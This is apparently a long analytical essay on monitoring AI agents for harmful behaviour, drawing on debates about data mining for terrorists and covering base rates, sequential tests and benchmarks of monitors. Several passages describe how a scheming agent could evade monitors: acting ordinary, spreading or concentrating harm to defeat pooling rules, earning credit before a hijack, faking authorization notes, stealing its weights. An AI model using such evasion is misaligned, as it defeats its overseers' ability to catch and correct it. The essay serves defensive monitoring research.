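In *Data Mining for Terrorists* (2006), the security expert Bruce Schneier assumed a system that monitors a trillion events a year, or about ten emails, calls, purchases and other events per American per day. He assumed that ten of the trillion events are terrorists plotting, and that the system misses 1 in 1,000 plots and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100 harmless events.

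A false-positive rate of one percent on a trillion events a year would produce 10 billion false alarms, or about 27 million a day and a billion for every real plot. Even at a rate of one in a million, which Schneier calls absurd, the police would have about 2,750 false alarms a day, and the detector would miss more of the plots.

Schneier contrasts this with credit card fraud. Americans had 900 million cards, and thieves used about 10 million of them each year. The same detector would flag nearly all of those and 8.9 million other cards, so about 53% of its flags would be correct. A false alarm also requires only a phone call to the cardholder.

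As a reader of Schneier's blog pointed out, the comparison isn't quite fair because it counts cards in one case and single events in the other. Police investigate people and wouldn't open a new case for each of a person's emails. Suppose the ten plots involve five people each, and the detector judges people instead of events, with the same error rates. It would flag 3 million innocent people and nearly all 50 plotters, or about 60,000 innocent people for each plotter. That ratio is about 17,000 times better than a billion to one, but the detector would still be useless if every flag led to an investigation.

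A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, largely agreed with the critics. Its 2008 report, *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists*, concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was neither feasible nor desirable as a goal. Software that looks for anomalies without a clear description of a threat will mostly find harmless activities, and the false leads will exhaust the investigators.

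But the committee made an exception that Jonas and Harper hadn't. Analysts may have good reason to search for a particular pattern, because terrorists have used it before or because there are only a few ways to attack a certain target. Such a search might catch only imitations of old plots, but it would still push terrorists toward untried methods, which are more likely to fail. The committee wanted these searches to guide investigators, but never to be the only basis for acting against someone.

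### The reply: rank, connect and search in stages

The computer scientists Jensen, Rattigan and Blau answered the false-alarm argument in *Information Awareness* (2003), three years before Schneier's essay. They were responding to earlier versions of the argument, including a letter to Congress from the Association for Computing Machinery. The association had estimated that a system that checked every American each month, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would wrongly flag as many as 3 million people a year. Jensen and colleagues pointed out that the system would tend to flag the same innocent people every month, so the estimate could be up to ten times too high.

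Their main objection was that nobody competent would build the system the critics had described, which examined each person in isolation, gave a yes or no verdict, and made a single pass through the data. A realistic system would rank people, so investigators could start at the top and choose where to stop. It would use connections between people, because terrorists are more likely than other people to be in contact with terrorists. It would also work in stages, gathering more data only on people who had scored high.

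A simulation tested the idea on 5,000 people in 1,000 groups of five, and 2 percent of the groups were terrorist cells. Everyone received a suspicion score drawn from a normal distribution, with terrorists scoring 1.5 standard deviations higher on average. Each person had four links to others, about half of them within the group. On a second pass, the program replaced each person's score with the average of that score and the scores of everyone linked to them. This usually lowers the score of an innocent person who scored high by chance, since their contacts tend to have low scores, and raises the score of a terrorist who scored low, since the rest of the cell tends to score higher.

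The possible gain is easiest to calculate if all links stay inside the group, so that each new score is the average of five independent scores. The average gap between terrorists and others remains 1.5, but the spread of the scores shrinks by a factor of √5. Measured in the new standard deviations, the gap is

1.5 × √5 ≈ 3.4

If the threshold is set to catch half of the terrorists, the first pass flags 6.7% of innocent people, for a likelihood ratio of 7.5. The second pass flags about 0.04%, for a likelihood ratio of roughly 1,250. Jensen and colleagues write that even extremely high estimates put potential terrorists at less than 1 in 10,000 people. At 1 in 10,000, about 1 in 1,300 people flagged by the first pass would be a terrorist, compared with about 1 in 9 flagged by the second.

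This is a serious answer to the critics because weak evidence about individuals can become strong evidence about a group. But the likelihood ratio improves only a few-fold when half the links lead outside the group, as in the main simulation. The staged version was less accurate than the full one, but it needed complete records on only about 10% of the people.

Jensen and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in their method. It does almost nothing against a terrorist who works alone. Terrorists who know about the system can avoid contacting each other or deliberately contact innocent people. The method also assumes that errors within a group are independent, which they usually aren't. Five friends who share a harmless interest in explosives might all score high for the same reason, and averaging their scores would only reinforce the mistake.

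The simulation was also an easy test. Terrorists made up 2% of the population, at least 200 times their real share. Jensen and colleagues judged the rankings by AUROC, the chance that a random terrorist scores higher than a random innocent person. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. They showed that using connections improves a ranking, but not that the top of a ranking would contain enough terrorists to be worth investigating in a population with a realistic share of them.

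Their reply does not address the first step of Jonas and Harper's argument. The simulation assumes that a program can already give terrorists higher scores on average than other people, and averaging the scores cannot help unless that is true. Jonas and Harper deny that anyone could build such a program from so few past attacks.

### Did anyone test the reply?

Nobody appears to have published a fair test, which would involve searching real records for plots that the designers didn't know about and counting the false alarms.

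DARPA's contractors used public information about the September 11 hijackers to show that some measures of the group's network changed as it went from dormant to active. But they already knew who the hijackers were, and they would also have needed to check how often the same measures change in harmless groups, such as a family planning a wedding. DARPA partly funded Jensen and colleagues through its link-discovery project, which continued after Total Information Awareness ended. *KOJAK* (2006), the final report on one part of the project, covers August 2001 to March 2006.

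Secrecy makes it hard to know how well data mining worked in practice. When senators asked in 2007 whether it had prevented any attacks, Harper (2007) replied that outsiders could hardly tell which programs used it, let alone whether it worked. At the same hearing, Taipale (2007) argued that counterterrorism needed predictive tools and that critics were wrong to dismiss them. In 2008 the National Research Council, which had studied these programs for the government, reported "little evidence of any effective evaluation" of those then in use.

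Schneier mentions one result from a real program, a *New York Times* report that the NSA's eavesdropping produced thousands of tips a month, all of which turned out to be false alarms. This reflects badly on the program, but it doesn't show whether the software ranked its tips or used connections in the way Jensen and colleagues proposed.

The telephone records program is a partial test. It followed connections through real data for years and arguably identified one previously unknown suspect, but it didn't score the whole population and then use the links to correct the scores. Later researchers still lacked real cases. Hung developed a method of screening for radicalization and tried it on data about online students and the customers of a home improvement store. To test it as a screening tool with known answers, Hung had to generate an artificial population.

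So the reply remains untested, but it does show that multiplying a population by an error rate isn't enough to determine whether pattern-based search is possible. That depends on how much information the records contain, and the public evidence on this is poor for terrorists.

### How monitoring agents is different

A company monitoring its own agents has several advantages over the NSA. The hijackers' traces were spread among banks, airlines, landlords and motor vehicle offices, under different spellings and with many gaps. An agent's instructions, commands and results are normally recorded together in one trajectory. Jensen and colleagues wanted records that a suspect can't avoid creating. Tool calls come closer to this than telephone calls do, because an agent can't affect anything outside its own text without making a tool call. Agents can falsify logs and companies can overlook them,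 but engineers can work on both problems.

A company can also put fresh copies of a model in the same situation a hundred times, change the instructions, and see how often the harmful act recurs, as Anthropic did after its own incidents. These reruns can provide much better evidence than an ambiguous flag alone. Terrorism investigators can't rerun the summer of 2001 with one fact changed to see whether al-Hazmi would still have joined the plot.

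Examples are also less scarce for AI agents. There are hundreds of real cases of common misconduct, such as exploiting how a task is scored, which makes the problem more like credit card fraud than terrorism. For rare schemes, developers can construct any number of synthetic attacks. The National Research Council accepted artificial data for early tests of counterterrorism software because experienced analysts can make the examples plausible. It warned that plausible examples still reflect their creators' assumptions, and that only real data can show whether a pattern works in the real world. Synthetic attacks by AI agents have the same limitation.

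The greatest difference may be the amount of work a false alarm creates. Three million flags were far too many when the FBI had to investigate each one. In Anthropic's wider scan, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, which would have taken people about 1.5 million hours at ten minutes each. With an automated second reader, monitoring can tolerate a false-positive rate that would have been unworkable for the police, provided that few of the false alarms reach people.

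Monitoring AI agents also harms privacy less than data mining for terrorists does, because a mistaken flag on an internal test run puts no innocent citizen under suspicion. But customers' trajectories can contain their messages, source code and medical questions, and when an employee opens a flagged one, those customers lose some privacy whether or not the agent did anything wrong.

In other ways, agents are harder to monitor than people. The 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider scan outnumber the population of the United States, and companies keep producing more. Terrorists adapt too, but a company can switch all its agents to a new model in a day, which may make patterns that worked on the old one useless.

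An agent may also know about the monitor. It could have read about monitoring methods in its training data, or come across the monitor's code while working on the company's software. Jonas and Harper's warning then applies, because an agent with a harmful plan could act as normally as possible. It is unclear how often agents would do this. Most of the misbehavior companies have found so far was not hidden very carefully, but companies would find the careless cases first.

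### Patterns, anomalies and leads

Jonas and Harper's argument against pattern-based search doesn't hold for the shortcuts that agents take every day, because examples are plentiful, the base rate is high, and a false alarm does little harm. The argument partly holds for rare schemes. Developers can replace the missing examples only with guesses, and most flags will still be false unless the likelihood ratio is very large.

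The National Research Council's exception suggests how to make a good guess about what to look for. Some harmful goals can be reached in only a few ways, however an agent words its thoughts. To steal a copy of its own model, for example, an agent has to gain access to the files that store the model and move a very large amount of data somewhere else. A monitor can look for those steps without knowing the agent's motive or how it would describe its plan.

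The committee also warned that judging intent from someone's associations or reading is much more subjective than judging capability from purchases or training. Monitoring for agents could similarly look for acts that give an agent the means to do harm, such as collecting passwords the task doesn't need or switching off a log. Honest agents sometimes do these things too, so the signs still need testing on harmless trajectories. Some sabotage, such as leaving out a security check, needs no unusual access.

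Almost all of the case against using anomaly detection to find terrorists also applies to monitoring AI agents. Agents constantly do odd things for innocent reasons, and a careful schemer would try to look ordinary. Unlike terrorists, thousands of agents can also be copies of one model. If most of them misbehave in the same way, an anomaly detector would flag the honest runs instead.

Anomaly detection makes more sense within a single repeated task. A company may have 1,000 runs of the same assignment to compare with one another, whereas there is no standard American to compare a terrorism suspect with. If an agent opened the password file in only one run, that run is worth checking, though the most likely explanation is still a harmless detour.

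Lead-based search is the part of Jonas and Harper's advice that transfers best. Anthropic's seven runs all came from one partner's environments, so once the first was found, the partner's other runs were an obvious place to look. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' shared software store linked trajectories that may have looked innocent read separately.

A link is only useful if it is much rarer among harmless trajectories than among harmful ones. For example, it is useful to link two agents that left messages for each other in a hidden file, but usually not two agents that run on the same model or installed the same popular package. Following such common links would bring in nearly every trajectory, much as three hops from one telephone number can reach a million others.

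Lead-based search also needs a first lead. The US government already had al-Hazmi's and al-Mihdhar's names, while a company may have no suspect until an outsider reports some damage. Pattern-based search can supply one, and when many agents act together it doesn't need high recall to do so. Suppose a monitor had only a 1% chance of flagging each of the 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the chances were independent, the probability of flagging at least one would be

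1 − 0.99^700 ≈ 99.9%

Copies of one model tend to look alike to a monitor, so the real probability would be lower. A reviewer would also have to recognize the one true flag among the false alarms before anyone could follow its links to the other 699. The same monitor would have its original 1% chance against a single agent working alone.

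## Combining evidence across the steps of a trajectory

At a base rate of ten in a million, one weak sign still leaves a harmful plan unlikely, but a monitor can combine signs from a trajectory's steps, which can number in the hundreds. It has to do this when a harmful plan consists of steps that an honest agent might also take. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, constructed several such plans for an agent that makes payments for a user. In one, a transfer of $9,500 would break the rules, so the agent makes three payments of $3,100 with ordinary messages in between. In another, the user asks the agent to pay the logistics lead, a file names Jake as the logistics lead, and the agent pays Olivia. Each payment looks fine on its own, so the monitor has to compare it with the other payments in the first case and with the file in the second.

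*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) measured how much a monitor misses if it looks at steps in isolation. In the paper's trajectories, an attacker steals data or deletes logs using only ordinary system tools. The paper tested nine measures of a single step, such as how unpredictable it is to a language model, with three models each. The best of the 27 combinations had an AUROC of 73%. When models instead scored the same trajectories on whether the agent kept to the role, goal and evidence that the user had authorized, AUROC rose to 97–99%. The comparison isn't exact, because the first AUROC seems to be for classifying steps and the second is for classifying trajectories. But the second method also reduced each trajectory to its single worst step, so the improvement came from knowing the task, not from a better way of combining scores.

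### Flagging on the worst step

The simplest way to combine steps is to score each one and flag the trajectory if any score reaches the threshold. If the false-positive rate per step is f and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless steps is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a monitor falsely flags each harmless step with probability f = 0.1%, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless trajectory of n = 200 steps is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Over 1,000 steps it is 63%. To flag only 1 in 100,000 harmless trajectories of 200 steps, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 20 million steps.

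The likelihood ratio can be much lower for a whole trajectory than for a single step. A monitor that flags 90% of harmful steps and 0.1% of harmless ones has a likelihood ratio of 900 per step. Suppose each trajectory has 200 steps, harmful trajectories contain one harmful step, and a trajectory is flagged if any of its steps is. The monitor then flags 92% of harmful trajectories and 18% of harmless ones, so the ratio per trajectory is about 5.

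The steps of a real trajectory aren't independent. A harmless habit that triggers one false alarm will often trigger several in the same trajectory. This clustering helps, because ten false alarms in one trajectory waste less of a reviewer's time than one in each of ten trajectories. Depending on how strongly false alarms cluster, the share of harmless trajectories flagged could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%.

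Averaging the scores keeps errors from accumulating but hides a short harmful episode. Suppose a monitor scores each step from 1 to 10. A harmful trajectory of 200 steps, with three at 9 and the rest at 1, averages 1.12. A harmless trajectory of the same length, with 30 slightly odd steps at 2 and the rest at 1, averages 1.15 and so looks more suspicious.

Google DeepMind ran into both problems with probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to score every token (a word or part of one). In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, some inside prompts close to a million tokens long.

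| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest scores anywhere in the prompt | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten neighboring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The middle row is the worst of five probes that used the highest scores. The best of the five missed 1.7% of attacks and flagged 1.9% of harmless prompts, so taking the maximum can work if the underlying scores are good. The harmful request in these prompts was also in one place, which favors a short window, but a window of ten tokens would not connect three payments made 50 steps apart.

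### Adding evidence up

*Peak + Accumulation* (2026), a proposal for scoring attacks that unfold over a conversation, argues for adding scores instead of averaging them. It cites security software that adds points to a risk score for every anomaly, so that many small signs eventually raise an alarm. But if steps can only add points, a long harmless trajectory will eventually raise an alarm too. To prevent this, ordinary steps need to lower the score slightly.

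The best rule for combining scores depends on how the harm is distributed across the steps, which a defender usually doesn't know in advance. For this reason, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) concludes that no way of pooling scores is right in general. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared four rules for spotting failed runs on 13 datasets. Scoring each run by its worst step was best or tied for best on only three of them. Averaging the three worst steps did significantly better than using the worst step alone on three datasets, and pooling helped most in arithmetic, where a wrong answer slightly disturbs several steps. The worst step alone worked well on agent tasks, where the failure was often a single step at which the agent gave up.

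More activity doesn't necessarily cause more false alarms. *TRACK* (2026), a study of money laundering, added ordinary transactions to innocent accounts and found no steady rise in false alarms when the detector pooled evidence selectively. Scores based on averages shifted more as the history grew.

A scheming agent could adapt to the rule the company uses, spreading the harm thinly across many steps if the rule looks at the worst step, or concentrating it in a few steps if the rule takes an average. The company can run both rules, but the combined false-positive rate may be as high as the sum of their individual rates.

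### The sequential probability ratio test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which combines evidence as it arrives. The test keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1. After each step, the monitor multiplies this ratio by the likelihood ratio of the new observation. A suspicious step might multiply the running ratio by 3, and a reassuring one might divide it by 3. Adding logarithms gives the same result, which is why people speak of summing evidence. The test flags the trajectory when the ratio reaches an upper threshold A and clears it when the ratio falls to a lower threshold B.

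The error rates the company wants determine the thresholds. Any trajectory that reaches A has shown evidence at least A times more common among harmful trajectories than among harmless ones. Recall must therefore be at least A times the false-positive rate, which gives

A ≈ recall / false-positive rate

B ≈ (1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate)

For 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, A is 0.9 / 0.00001 = 90,000, and B is about 0.1. If each sign multiplies the ratio by three, ten independent signs give 3^10 = 59,049, which is below A, and eleven give 177,147, which is above it. In the earlier example, with ten harmful trajectories in a million, a ratio of 90,000 brings the odds that a trajectory is harmful to roughly even.

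The lower threshold is dangerous for monitoring agents. Three reassuring signs worth a factor of three each would take the ratio down to 1/27 and clear the trajectory, so an agent could behave well until it was cleared and then carry out a harmful plan. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that never clears a trajectory. It relies on the theorem that a gambler who starts with $1 and plays at fair odds has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever reaching $100,000, however long the game lasts. In harmless trajectories, the running ratio behaves like that gambler's money, so a threshold of 100,000 limits the false alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 for trajectories of any length. A monitor can therefore check after every step without false alarms accumulating as they do under the worst-step rule.

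Good behavior still earns credit in this version, because it lowers the ratio that later evidence has to raise. That is a serious flaw if an agent starts out harmless and a planted instruction hijacks it at step 150. A method called CUSUM, for cumulative sum, removes the credit by never letting the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln(likelihood ratio of step t))

The total can now restart at any step, which gives a harmless trajectory more chances to reach the threshold. To guarantee a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 over 200 steps, the threshold on the ratio has to be 200 times higher, at 20 million. Reaching it takes sixteen signs instead of eleven.

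Nobody appears to have run such a test on agents at error rates close to these. Sadhuka and colleagues used their test to catch mathematics and question-answering runs that would end in a wrong answer. On one set of questions, with a permitted false-positive rate of 40%, it flagged 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones. Applying the same 40% limit directly to the underlying scores would have flagged 60% of the successful runs. This supports the statistical method, but a false-positive rate of 31% is 31,000 times a rate of 1 in 100,000.

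### Eleven signs with one innocent cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the signs are independent among harmful trajectories and among harmless ones. Suppose a company asks an agent to test its defenses. The agent collects passwords, scans the network, opens files outside its own project and deletes its temporary files afterward. Each of these may be three times as common in harmful trajectories as in harmless ones. But here they all have the same innocent cause, the assignment, so the second sign adds almost no evidence to the first.

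Say that 1 in 1,000 harmless trajectories is an authorized security test that shows all eleven signs. Even if every harmful trajectory shows them too, the true likelihood ratio of the full set is at most

1 / 0.001 = 1,000

A monitor that multiplies likelihood ratios of three for eleven signs gets a combined ratio of 177,147 and estimates a 64% chance of harm. But in a million trajectories, about 1,000 security tests and at most ten harmful trajectories show all eleven signs, so at most about 1% of these flags are right. A combined ratio of 90,000 requires that innocent explanations together produce the whole pattern in no more than 1 in 90,000 harmless trajectories, and adding more signs with the same cause doesn't help meet that requirement.

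In the DeepMind tests, for example, a probe that used the highest moving average of its token scores flagged 1% of ordinary short prompts but 75% of harmless conversations about computer security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given the whole conversation, flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 20% of the security conversations.

One remedy is to compare a trajectory with others from the same kind of task. In a security test, collecting passwords is expected, so it isn't evidence of a harmful plan, but sending them to an outside address still is. A monitor can first check the instructions for an innocent explanation, then count only the signs that the explanation doesn't predict. This works less well if the agent can supply the explanation itself, for instance by writing a note that the test is authorized.

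Another approach is to estimate the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence of scores instead of multiplying the ratios for each step. *E-valuator* does this with a simple classifier trained on a few hundred labeled runs. Failed answers are easy to collect, but a classifier for rare schemes would have to be trained on synthetic attacks.

A company can also leave the ratio unchanged and set the threshold by experiment. It runs the monitor on harmless trajectories and records the highest total each one reaches. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves that a guarantee on average risk obtained this way holds however strongly the steps within a trajectory depend on each other, as long as the past trajectories and the new one come from the same mix. The sample then includes the security tests, so the threshold rises to allow for them.

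The minimum sample size in *E-valuator* amounts to the rule of three, by which a company needs about 300,000 harmless trajectories to be 95% sure that the false-positive rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. With only that many, the threshold is the highest total in the sample. A large company has 300,000 trajectories, but at a base rate of ten in a million, about three of them would be harmful. If one of those had the highest total, the monitor would not flag any trajectory with a lower one, so someone has to read the highest-scoring trajectories before the company relies on the threshold. A new kind of task also brings innocent causes of high totals that the sample doesn't contain.

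### Having a model judge the whole record

A language model that reads the entire trajectory doesn't need a formula for the dependence between signs. The user asked for a security test in the instructions, so the model can discount all eleven signs together. It can also detect that Olivia and Jake are different people, which adding up separate step scores would not reveal.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much seeing the full history helps a monitor catch attacks. They built about 6,200 synthetic transcripts, including attacks in which a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. With a false-positive rate of at most 10%, a monitor that saw only the agent's latest message caught 78% of these attacks, while the same model with the full history caught 96%.

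The full history didn't help the monitor detect a second kind of attack, in which an instruction planted in a tool's output hijacks the agent. Its AUROC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. Pramod and colleagues had prompted it to judge the combined intent of all the tasks, and in the harmless transcripts the agent had received the same planted instruction and refused it. The monitor reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent followed it. When they prompted it to judge only the agent's current action, still with the full history, AUROC rose to 0.985.

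Long records cause a different failure. Yang and colleagues padded trajectories from the payment scenario with extra email and file searches until some exceeded 50,000 tokens. They inserted a violation at the beginning, middle or end, and paired each harmful trajectory with a harmless one that differed only in the violation. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, rated each trajectory's suspiciousness from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated the suspicion gap, which is the average score of the harmful trajectories minus that of the harmless ones.

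With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was reasonable on short trajectories and close to zero above 50,000 tokens. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors scored harmless trajectories higher than harmful ones, which Yang and colleagues call paranoia. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the trajectories are ranked in the wrong order. Some models also refused to assess trajectories. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused all the split-payment trajectories under 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help launder money.

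In the proposed fix, one model reads the full trajectory and writes a neutral ledger of the relevant facts, such as who was paid, how much and on whose instructions. A second model is given only the ledger and assigns the score. This raised the gap to more than 1.5 points for most types of violation in the longest trajectories, though the weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, improved little on the harder types.

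The comparison favors the ledger because its first model had a separate prompt for each type of violation, while the standard monitor had a general prompt that told it, among other things, that actions without explicit authorization are not suspicious. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows how much it can help to tell a model what to look for. Xu asked nine models whether an assistant had revealed another customer's data, in cases where the revealed value was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. Telling the models to check for that raised their average accuracy from 59% to 84%. A company that knows which violations it fears should probably use a ledger, but the ledger experiment doesn't show that one would catch a plan nobody had thought of.

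A ledger can also carry evidence from one session to the next. Xu cites an experiment in which an agent spread an attack over several proposed code changes. These gradual attacks evaded detection 93% of the time, and adding a monitor that tracked suspicious connections between the changes cut this to 47%. Monitors that were only given more of the history did substantially worse.

He and colleagues used a language model to describe each step in fixed categories, and a formula to convert that description into a measure of deviation from the authorized task and add it to a slowly decaying total. With the two larger models they tried, this method left at least 95.8% of harmless trajectories unflagged in each of three domains and detected most trajectories that drifted from the task. However, there were only 80 harmless trajectories, and the trajectories averaged eight steps. The method did poorly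 when an agent appeared to check its work without really doing so, except in desktop tasks where the monitor's input showed that the job was already finished.

Even a perfect reader of one record has a limit. Xu expresses it with the total variation distance, TV, which is 0 if harmful and harmless runs produce exactly the same records equally often and 1 if their records never overlap. The average of a monitor's recall and the share of harmless records it correctly passes can't exceed

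1/2 + TV/2

Sabotage can leave the same record as an accidental bug, as in the earlier example of the omitted security check. TV is then 0, and no monitor can tell the two apart from the record alone. Only evidence from outside the record, such as a rerun, can help.

### Warning early or waiting for more evidence

Waiting for more signs before flagging an agent lowers the false-positive rate but gives the agent more time. If each sign triples the odds that the agent has a harmful plan, a monitor must wait for about two more signs to cut its false-positive rate to a tenth. At 90% recall, it needs five signs for a false-positive rate of 1% and eleven for a rate of 1 in 100,000. If a sign appears every ten steps, the stricter monitor flags the agent 60 steps later, when the agent may already have finished.

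*PreAct-Bench* cuts each trajectory off before the first openly unethical act and tests how well monitors can predict whether one is coming. It measures performance with F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. Half the trajectories are harmful, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0.667. Human annotators averaged 0.907 after the researchers removed those who did very badly, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.815. Guard models, which companies train specifically to recognize unsafe content, scored between 0.18 and 0.26 because they missed most of the harmful cases. Scores rose as monitors saw more of the steps before the act, from 40% to all of them.

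GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the harmful trajectories and apparently raised no false alarms on the 500 or so harmless ones, though by the rule of three its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Asking models to reason before answering made their results worse. One version of the open model Qwen3 missed 27% of harmful trajectories without reasoning and 52% with it. When reasoning, it tended to examine steps one at a time or to take a formal procedure as proof of good intentions. The trajectories have only five to ten steps, so they don't show how early a monitor could give warning in a run of several hundred steps.

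Forecasts made earlier have more false alarms. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a system to predict when a conversation will turn unsafe, described in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*. It predicted 88.3% of the failures, on average 2.4 turns ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 12.3%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 7. At these rates, if ten in a million trajectories were harmful, the system would warn of about nine of them in advance and raise about 123,000 false alarms.

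An early flag can also be a false alarm when a trajectory looks dangerous but the agent then refuses to do harm. Pramod and colleagues cut off some of their transcripts where the agent was about to do harm and had it refuse instead. When the refusal came at the first harmful step, most monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these transcripts, even though there was no harm to prevent.

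They also marked a window in each harmful transcript, from when the agent first committed to anything harmful until it carried out the main goal. On the split-up requests, monitors that caught 78–96% of the attacks raised their first flag inside the window in only 14–50% of cases, nearly always because they flagged too soon. Many of those early flags fell on preparatory steps, which makes them useful to a company that only wants to find harmful trajectories. But a company that interrupts agents automatically would often stop them before they had done anything wrong. Monitors are generally worse at locating harmful steps than at recognizing harmful trajectories. On *HINTBench* (2026), which covers risky behavior that no attacker has provoked, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 80 out of 100 for recognizing risky trajectories and 46 for locating the risky steps.

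How long to wait should depend on what the agent can do next. While it is only reading files, or editing a copy that someone can restore, waiting does little harm and the evidence improves. Before it sends data outside the company or deletes a backup, the monitor should decide with whatever evidence it has. Pausing the agent and sending the trajectory to a second, more careful check requires a much lower likelihood ratio than stopping the agent permanently. This approach works for plans that take time to prepare. In the split-up requests studied by Pramod and colleagues, the window was typically ten messages long, but in the hijackings it was two, so a monitor has almost no sequence to read before the harm is done.

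## Measuring false alarms at realistic base rates

Nearly all published test results for monitors come from test sets in which attacks are common. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of programs that look for hijacked or misbehaving agents. In test sets that mixed harmful and harmless cases, 16% to 86% of the cases were attacks or other anomalies. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six didn't test on data from a second source. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed better evaluations.

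Testers include this many attacks to measure recall. At a base rate of ten in a million, a random sample would need about ten million trajectories to contain 100 harmful ones. But adding attacks makes several popular summary scores misleading.

### What accuracy, F1 and AUROC leave out

The example monitor from earlier flags 90% of harmful trajectories and 1% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, its accuracy is 94.5%. Its F1 is 0.94, from the formula

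F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a million trajectories, ten of them harmful, the same monitor with the same threshold has an F1 of 0.002, because its precision drops from 98.9% to 0.09%. Pramod and colleagues left F1 out of their misuse benchmark for this reason.

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. It doesn't change with the mix of harmful and harmless cases, but most of the area lies at false-positive rates too high for any company to accept.

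Suppose monitor A scores 90% of harmful trajectories above every harmless one and the other 10% below all of them. Monitor B scores every harmful trajectory above 90% of the harmless ones and below the other 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. In a million trajectories with ten harmful ones, A can flag nine of the ten with no false alarms, while B raises about 100,000 false alarms before it flags any harmful trajectory.

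Real monitors also differ, but by less than that. On harmful requests that a user had split into innocent-looking parts, two of the monitors Pramod and colleagues tested had AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.911. At false-positive rates of at most 10%, the first caught 78% of the attacks and the second 94%.

### Recomputing precision for another base rate

Recall and the false-positive rate at one threshold are enough to calculate precision at any base rate, using the earlier formula from Bayes' rule. This assumes that the harmful and harmless cases a company encounters resemble those in the test and differ only in their proportions.

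If a paper gives precision but not the false-positive rate, the odds form of Bayes' rule can still be used to estimate precision at other base rates. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports a precision of 97–99% for spotting failed runs, but 144 of the 165 runs had failed, so flagging every run would have given a precision of 87%. A precision of 98% means the odds that a flagged run failed are 49 to 1. The odds of failure before any flag were 6.9 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 49 / 6.9, or about 7. With the same likelihood ratio, precision would be about 7% if only one run in 100 failed. According to the paper, no real deployment has such a high failure rate, and most flags would be false at realistic rates.

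A precision-recall curve shows precision at each level of recall as the threshold moves. The area under it, often called average precision or AUPRC, reflects the false alarms a reviewer would see, but only at the test set's base rate. Random scores give an average precision about equal to the share of harmful cases. A result of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on a test set that is half harmful, but would be excellent if one case in 1,000 were harmful.

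Abbasi and colleagues recalculated the precision-recall curve for several attack rates by recomputing precision at every threshold. A small neural network with an AUROC of 0.936 had an average precision of 0.70 when 10% of trajectories were attacks, 0.38 at 2% and 0.27 at 1%.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is another useful measure. The tester picks a false-positive rate, sets the threshold to match, and reports the share of harmful trajectories that the monitor flags. The result doesn't depend on the base rate, but it's only informative if the chosen false-positive rate is close to one the company can handle.

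### A respectable AUROC with mostly false alarms

Abbasi and colleagues ran their main tests on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic trajectories from five fields, including banking and email. In many of them, an instruction planted in a tool's output hijacks the agent. One of their detectors, a simple statistical model called a logistic regression, used counts of the tools an agent called and features such as trajectory length. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data.

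On new trajectories, the monitor caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of trajectories were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. At the base rate used earlier, ten in a million, about one flag in 25,000 would be a real attack.

The result also depends heavily on which harmless cases are in the test. Of the 825 harmless trajectories, 225 were hard negatives, which look suspicious. The detector flagged 39% of those and 12% of the ordinary ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless trajectories were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The choice of harmless cases alone can therefore triple the reported precision.

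A second detector, which looked only at the words in each trajectory, had an AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alarms on the 825 harmless trajectories. But each category in AgentDrift came from its own template, and the detector could recognize the templates from clues that company traffic won't contain. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless trajectories in the training data and only 5% of the attacked ones.

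### New tools and a second benchmark

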